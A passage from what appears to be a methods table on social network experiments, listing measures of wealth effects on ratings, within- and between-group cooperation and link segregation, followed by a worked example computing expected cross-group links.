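| Effect of wealth on ratings | Compare ratings of rich and poor players who give the same share | Richer players have better scores |
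| Cooperation across groups | Report it separately within and between groups | It is high within groups and low between them |
| Segregation of links | Compare the number of links between groups with the number expected by chance | There are far fewer than expected |

For the last row, suppose a network has two groups of ten people and 60 links. Of the 190 possible pairs, 100 cross the group boundary, so random linking would produce $60 \times 100/190 \approx 32$ links between the groups. If there are only 16, half of the expected contact is missing, even if everyone cooperates with all their partners.
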